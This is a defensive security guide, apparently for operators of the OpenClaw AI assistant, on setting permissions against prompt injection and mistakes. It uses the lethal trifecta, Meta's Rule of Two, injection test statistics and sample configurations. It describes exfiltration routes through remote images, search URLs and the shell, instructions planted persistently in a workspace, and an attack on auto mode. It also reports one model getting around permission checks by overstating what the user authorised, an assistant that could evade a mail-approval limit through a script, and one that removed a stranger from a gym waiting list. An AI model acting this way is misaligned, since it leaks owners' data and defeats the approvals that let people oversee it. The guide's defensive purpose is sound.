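1. What could anyone lose? This includes files, mail, money and reputation, and also things that belong to other people, such as a place on a waiting list. For files, the operator notes whether a copy exists that the assistant can't reach.
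2. Who can message the assistant, and do they all trust one another?
3. What does it read that outsiders wrote? Web pages, mail and attachments count, as do shared documents, calendar invitations and third-party skills.
4. Which credentials can it use? These include any login stored in a file that its user account can open, and any website where its browser is signed in.
5. Which of its possible actions can nobody undo?
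6. Is anyone available to answer a prompt, and at what hours?

The answers should cover everything the assistant could do, not just what the owner plans to ask for. For example, an owner may want an assistant only to watch an inbox for emails from a school, but if its login can also send mail, the answers should cover sending too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

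### The lethal trifecta

Some kinds of access are fairly harmless alone but dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the example of an assistant that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft.

Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep rewording an instruction until one version gets through. In later posts, he argues that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove without making the assistant much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became widely available in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests, but it doesn't stop hostile text from reaching the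 model.

The routes by which data can leave are easy to overlook. Without approval, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email only to its user's own inbox, but those emails could contain images stored on other people's servers. Willison describes how loading such an image could pass data to an attacker. Notion's assistant could leak data through a web search because its search tool accepted complete web addresses. An OpenClaw assistant in full mode has a shell with network access, so it can send data out unless a firewall or sandbox blocks it.

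The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An attacker who wants to destroy the owner's photos doesn't need a way to receive them, and an assistant can delete them by mistake even without an attacker.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and also covers some kinds of damage. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

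- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

In Meta's example, an attacker tries to trick an email assistant into forwarding private mail. The developer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no private data, or require a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient before the assistant sends it. Each option blocks the attack at a different point and removes a different feature.

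A shell in full mode can change things and communicate externally, and on a personal laptop it can also open private files. An assistant with this shell already has two properties, so it shouldn't read anything from outsiders unless someone supervises it.

Meta counts the three properties "in one session" and assumes that a new session starts without the earlier text, but an unsandboxed OpenClaw agent can by default read every other session on its gateway. Files can also carry instructions from one session to the next. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites experiments in which attackers planted lasting instructions in an agent's workspace over several steps. These attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that strongly resisted single-message injections. An operator should therefore count the properties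 across the whole gateway unless something keeps its sessions and files separate.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule also works poorly for background jobs, where asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective. An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. For example, a machine with no private data can still attack other computers if a web page manipulates its assistant.

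### How likely manipulation is

The operator also needs a rough idea of how often a hostile text would succeed. The July 2026 test that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic helps because it includes results with permission checks off. It made 720 attempts per model across 72 scenarios. The last column below is calculated from those results, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Model and permission setting | Successful attacks | Attacks needed for an even chance of at least one success |
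|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | Unknown |
| Recent Claude models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average | About 770 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Auto-review | 5.83%, or 42 of 720 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Full Access | 19.03%, or 137 of 720 | 4 |

OpenClaw's full mode has no reviewing model, so the closest matches are the rows for Claude Code with permission checks off and Codex with Full Access. The match is imperfect because those products give the model different instructions and tools than OpenClaw does.

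Zero successes in 720 attempts would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence if the attempts were independent. But there were ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and repeating a scenario is less informative than trying a new one. If only the scenarios count as independent, the true rate could be as high as 4%. The test also used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the model in use.

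Results with adaptive attackers are less reassuring. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, reports a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the older Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. If 0.41% is the chance per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a few scenarios probably account for most of the successes.

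New attack techniques can also make a good average irrelevant. In late August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which Rehberger says works 80% of the time. Less than three weeks earlier, Willison had responded to the zero-success result by asking for more independent confirmation.

Anthropic had released two newer versions of Fable by November, when *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the latest one. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the earlier release's system card, resistance to injection through outside content had improved. But Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks, including by overstating what the user had authorised. A model that resists injection better may therefore still need limits that it can't get around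 by claiming permission it doesn't have.

Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's defences succeeded only 17% of the time on average. Those scenarios included attempts to escape the sandbox, so the figure isn't comparable with the injection rates above.

A strong current model should resist most ordinary hostile emails, but a skilled attacker who targets the owner may well succeed. With a weaker model, an attack could succeed within the first dozen hostile emails. The settings should therefore keep any single successful attack from causing a loss the owner couldn't accept.

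### The decision table

The operator compares the six answers with the table and applies every row that fits. Full mode is acceptable only if no other row fits.

| Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| People who don't trust one another can message the assistant | Split the deployment, with a separate gateway for each group |
| The assistant reads text from outsiders, can reach private data or important systems, and can send or change things, with nobody to supervise it | Isolate it so that at least one of these is no longer true |
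| It can delete the only copy of something, or has a login that can message other people, spend money or change permissions | Require approval for those actions |
| It runs commands where a mistake or theft would matter, or where outside text could reach the command tool | Require an allowlist for routine commands |
| None of the above | Full mode is acceptable |

People who don't trust one another need separate gateways because they would otherwise share the assistant's tools. An approval prompt doesn't solve this, since somebody still has to decide whose request to approve.

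An unsupervised assistant with all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two needs isolation because a manipulated model could complete an attack before anyone noticed. Human approval would satisfy the rule only if someone were there to give it. An allowlist isn't enough either, because a harmful action may use the same mail tool as a useful one.

Approval suits the named actions because they are rare and can do a lot of harm, so each prompt is likely to be worth the interruption. Approval works only if the assistant can't do the same thing another way. If an owner requires approval for the mail tool but leaves the shell in full mode, the assistant may be able to find the mail login in a file and send the message from a script.

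For routine commands, an allowlist limits both mistakes and attacks to programs the operator has thought about. The `allowlist`, `ask` and `auto` modes all provide one. `allowlist` suits a setup where nobody can deal with unlisted commands, `ask` suits one where a person can, and `auto` suits one where a good reviewing model can, with a person as the fallback.

Full mode remains for machines on which a wrong command would cost less than the prompts and the work of maintaining a list.

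### Sending, spending, deleting and changing permissions

Each of these actions needs its own limit because each can cause different damage. The operator should also decide in advance which actions need approval, because a manipulated assistant could classify its own request as routine and skip approval.

Nobody can recall a message once the recipient has read it, so limits on messaging have to apply before the assistant sends anything. The assistant can usually message its owner freely in plain text, but messages to anyone else should wait for the owner's approval. The approval prompt should show the recipient, the text and any attachments, since an attacker may change only one of them.

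The owner can cap losses from spending, for example by giving the assistant a prepaid card. If the card holds $50, the owner can't lose more than $50. Purchases within the cap may not need approval if the owner can accept losing the whole amount. The assistant's running costs need a limit too. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends caps on tool calls, retries and spending, because an assistant stuck in a loop can run up a large bill.

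Deletion is the easiest action to make reversible. If the assistant moves files to a holding folder instead of erasing them, or the owner keeps backups that the assistant can't reach, deleting a file can count as a routine command. Otherwise, the owner should approve deletions in batches and see how many files each batch contains.

Permission changes can do harm long after the task ends. These include sharing a folder, approving a new sender, installing a plugin or loosening the assistant's own settings. The assistant should never be able to approve such changes itself, and it should not need to make most of them. In OpenClaw, the operator should set `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to `false`, though the assistant could still get around this through a shell in full mode.

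Some harmful actions don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The assistant had also booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed. An owner can cover such cases by requiring approval for any change to another person's booking, account or records.

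### Settings for the three deployments

The table gives a starting point for each deployment, using the settings OpenClaw documented in late 2026. The operator should set command limits in both the gateway's configuration and the host policy.

| | Dedicated machine | Everyday laptop | Team channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can message it | The owner | The owner | Listed members, who have to mention it by name |
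| Text from outsiders | None; web and browser tools denied | Mail and web pages, which a separate agent reads | Documents that members share |
| `tools.exec.mode` | `full` | `auto` with a strong reviewing model, otherwise `ask`; the mail agent has no `exec` | `allowlist` |
| `askFallback` | Not needed | `deny` | `deny` |
| `tools.sessions.visibility` | `all` | `self` | `self` |
| Logins | None that can send mail or spend money | Read-only access to mail | The assistant's own company accounts |
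| Actions that need approval | None | Messaging others, spending, deleting files without a backup, changing permissions | The same, with an administrator answering |

### The dedicated machine

The old desktop holds only copies of receipts, and the assistant on it reads nothing from outsiders. None of the stricter rows in the decision table applies, so full mode is acceptable.

Suppose the owner gives the assistant its own email address and asks shops to send receipts there. Anyone who learns the address can send text to the assistant. The receipts show where the owner lives and shops, and the shell can send them out, so the machine now has all three parts of the trifecta. Full mode is no longer acceptable, although the computer and its files are the same as before.

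Here, protection comes from isolation. The owner can turn on the container sandbox in `all` mode, mount only the receipts folder, and leave the container's network off. Setting the host policy to `deny` stops commands from running outside the sandbox. A separate program can save the attachments to the folder, so the assistant doesn't need a mail login. Any messaging tool it has should reach only the owner. A hostile receipt could still make the assistant misfile or delete receipts, but the owner has copies.

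### The everyday laptop

On the laptop, the owner wants help with mail and files. A single agent doing both could access private data, read text from outsiders and run commands, so the owner creates two agents. The mail agent reads messages and reports to the owner but can't run commands. The file agent can run commands but can't read mail or browse the web.

An example configuration in OpenClaw's older security guide shows how to restrict an agent like the mail reader. It selects the `messaging` profile and denies the command tools (`group:runtime`), the file tools (`group:fs`), and the tools for starting or messaging other sessions. The owner should also turn off `tools.agentToAgent.enabled` so that hostile text in an email can't reach the file agent as a message. Setting `tools.sessions.visibility` to `self` also prevents the file agent from reading such text in the mail agent's history.

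The mail agent still has private data and reads outside text, so it must not be able to message strangers without approval. The file agent needs its limits too, because a downloaded document can contain hostile instructions. Turning on `strictInlineEval` makes OpenClaw require approval when it detects program code in a command.

The two agents share a gateway and a user account, so this split reduces the risk without creating a trust boundary. An owner who can't accept a leak of old mail should use the separate mailbox described earlier.

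Suppose the owner later disconnects the mail account and uses the assistant only to tidy files they made themselves. The mail agent is no longer necessary, and an outsider has almost no way to manipulate the file agent. Full mode still isn't acceptable, because the assistant could misunderstand "free up some space" and delete the only copy of ten years of photos. This setup doesn't meet Willison's test for the trifecta, which is why the table has a separate row for deletion. If the owner then makes a backup that the assistant can't reach, deletions no longer need approval. The allowlist stays as long as a wrong command could damage anything else on the laptop.

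### The team channel

The team's assistant answers questions about project files and runs a few standard reports. It doesn't need to run arbitrary commands, so the administrator allows only the reporting programs and limits their arguments. Any other command fails without an approval prompt, so members can't approve their own unusual requests. A member who needs a new report asks the administrator to add it.

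Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* and OpenClaw's own guidance both recommend a dedicated machine and separate accounts. A bot account with restricted permissions keeps the assistant from inheriting access to everything the person who installed it can open. It also makes the assistant easier to cut off, because disabling the bot account doesn't lock anyone out of their work.

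Two more settings in OpenClaw's older guide reduce accidental leaks and stray instructions in a shared channel, but they don't protect members from a hostile colleague. The setting `session.dmScope: "per-channel-peer"` keeps members' private conversations separate, and `contextVisibility: "allowlist"` removes quoted messages from people who aren't on the list.

Suppose a contractor joins for a week and shouldn't see the salary files that the assistant uses for one of its reports. The members no longer all trust one another with the same data, so the contractor gets a separate gateway that holds only the project files they need. A limited role on the existing gateway would take less work, but OpenClaw's roles don't isolate users.

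### A job that runs while everyone is asleep

For the nightly photo backup, an administrator can schedule the fixed `rsync` command with the option `--max-delete=50`, which stops `rsync` from deleting more than 50 files in one run. If someone empties the photo folder by mistake, the backup loses at most 50 photos that night, and `rsync` reports an error. Because this option limits the damage, the backup can run overnight without anyone approving it.

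Now suppose the job has to read several news websites each morning, summarise them and email the summary to the owner's relatives. It needs a model, reads outside text and sends messages while nobody is awake to check them. The owner can keep it safe by removing private data. The job can run on a separate gateway in a disposable virtual machine that has no mail history or personal files, and its only login can be for a mail service that sends only to the relatives' addresses. A hostile web page could then put false or rude text in the summary, but it couldn't steal the owner's mail. If the owner later adds the family calendar to the summary, a hostile page could get at the relatives' private plans, so somebody should approve each summary before it goes out.

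### How official guidance differs

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued this advice jointly in May 2026. Read strictly, it rules out full mode on most machines, and access to a private mailbox even with approvals.

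The decision table is more permissive than the agencies' guidance because it is meant for private owners. The agencies wrote mainly for government, critical infrastructure and industry, where a failure can harm people who had no say in the decision. They put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A private owner can accept the risk of losing their own receipts, and an assistant with unrestricted access to a nearly empty computer can't do much harm. The case for permissive settings is weaker for a mailbox, which also contains things other people wrote in confidence.

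The agencies' guidance on consequential actions largely matches the table. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records, and want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. They also advise against letting agents change their own privileges, and recommend starting with little access and increasing it in stages.

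The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, whose advice also covers individuals, recommends requiring approval before an agent sends external email, deletes data, changes permissions, makes payments or executes code. All of these except code execution match the table. If all code needed approval, an OpenClaw user would get a prompt for almost every shell command, and people soon stop reading prompts that frequent. Requiring it makes more sense for the assistants in the centre's examples, which update customer records or search documents and rarely need to run code.

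Having a reviewing model check routine commands and a person approve the named actions would fit the advice of both Anthropic and the agencies, although they seem to disagree about human approval. Anthropic made a reviewing model the default after an experiment in which people answering a long series of routine prompts approved most of the dangerous commands. The agencies recommend human approval at a few important points, and they also suggest using a second agent to check tasks against policy.

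Microsoft assumes in its guidance that some attacks will succeed. The security company Straiker quotes its advice to "reduce the agent's ability to cause harm even when successfully manipulated". OpenClaw's developers make the same assumption in their order of defence, but leave it to the operator to reduce the harm. The two approaches lead to similar settings if the operator has already isolated the assistant, but a default OpenClaw installation on a laptop lacks limits that Microsoft's advice calls for.

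### When to review the settings

The settings are only as good as the answers behind them, and small changes can make those answers wrong. An operator should go through the six questions again after any of these events:

- The assistant gets a new channel, or an existing channel starts accepting more people.
- Someone joins or leaves the group that can message it, or starts a different job.
- It gets a new credential, or an existing one gains more rights.
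- The operator installs or updates a plugin or skill.
- It starts reading a new kind of outside content, such as mail, web pages or shared documents.
- The operator pairs another device or mounts another folder.
- A supervised task becomes a scheduled one.
- The operator switches to another model or installs a new OpenClaw release.

When someone leaves, the operator should remove them from the list of senders and replace any password or token they knew. The operator should also revoke a credential created only for a week-long experiment when the experiment ends.

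A clean scan is not enough to establish that a new skill is safe. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,453 submissions to ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, in which three scanners rarely agreed. More than 80% of the suspect skills were flagged by only one scanner, and just 0.69% were flagged by all three. The scanners look for different problems, so a clean result from one means little. The operator should also consider what the assistant could read, send or change if the skill turned out to be malicious.

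Changing the model can matter as much as adding a plugin. In the July test, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access as against recent Claude models with permission checks off. An owner who switches to a cheaper model may need stricter settings, even if nothing else changes.

The operator should also rerun `openclaw approvals get` after an update, since a changed default, like the one in April 2026, is easy to miss.
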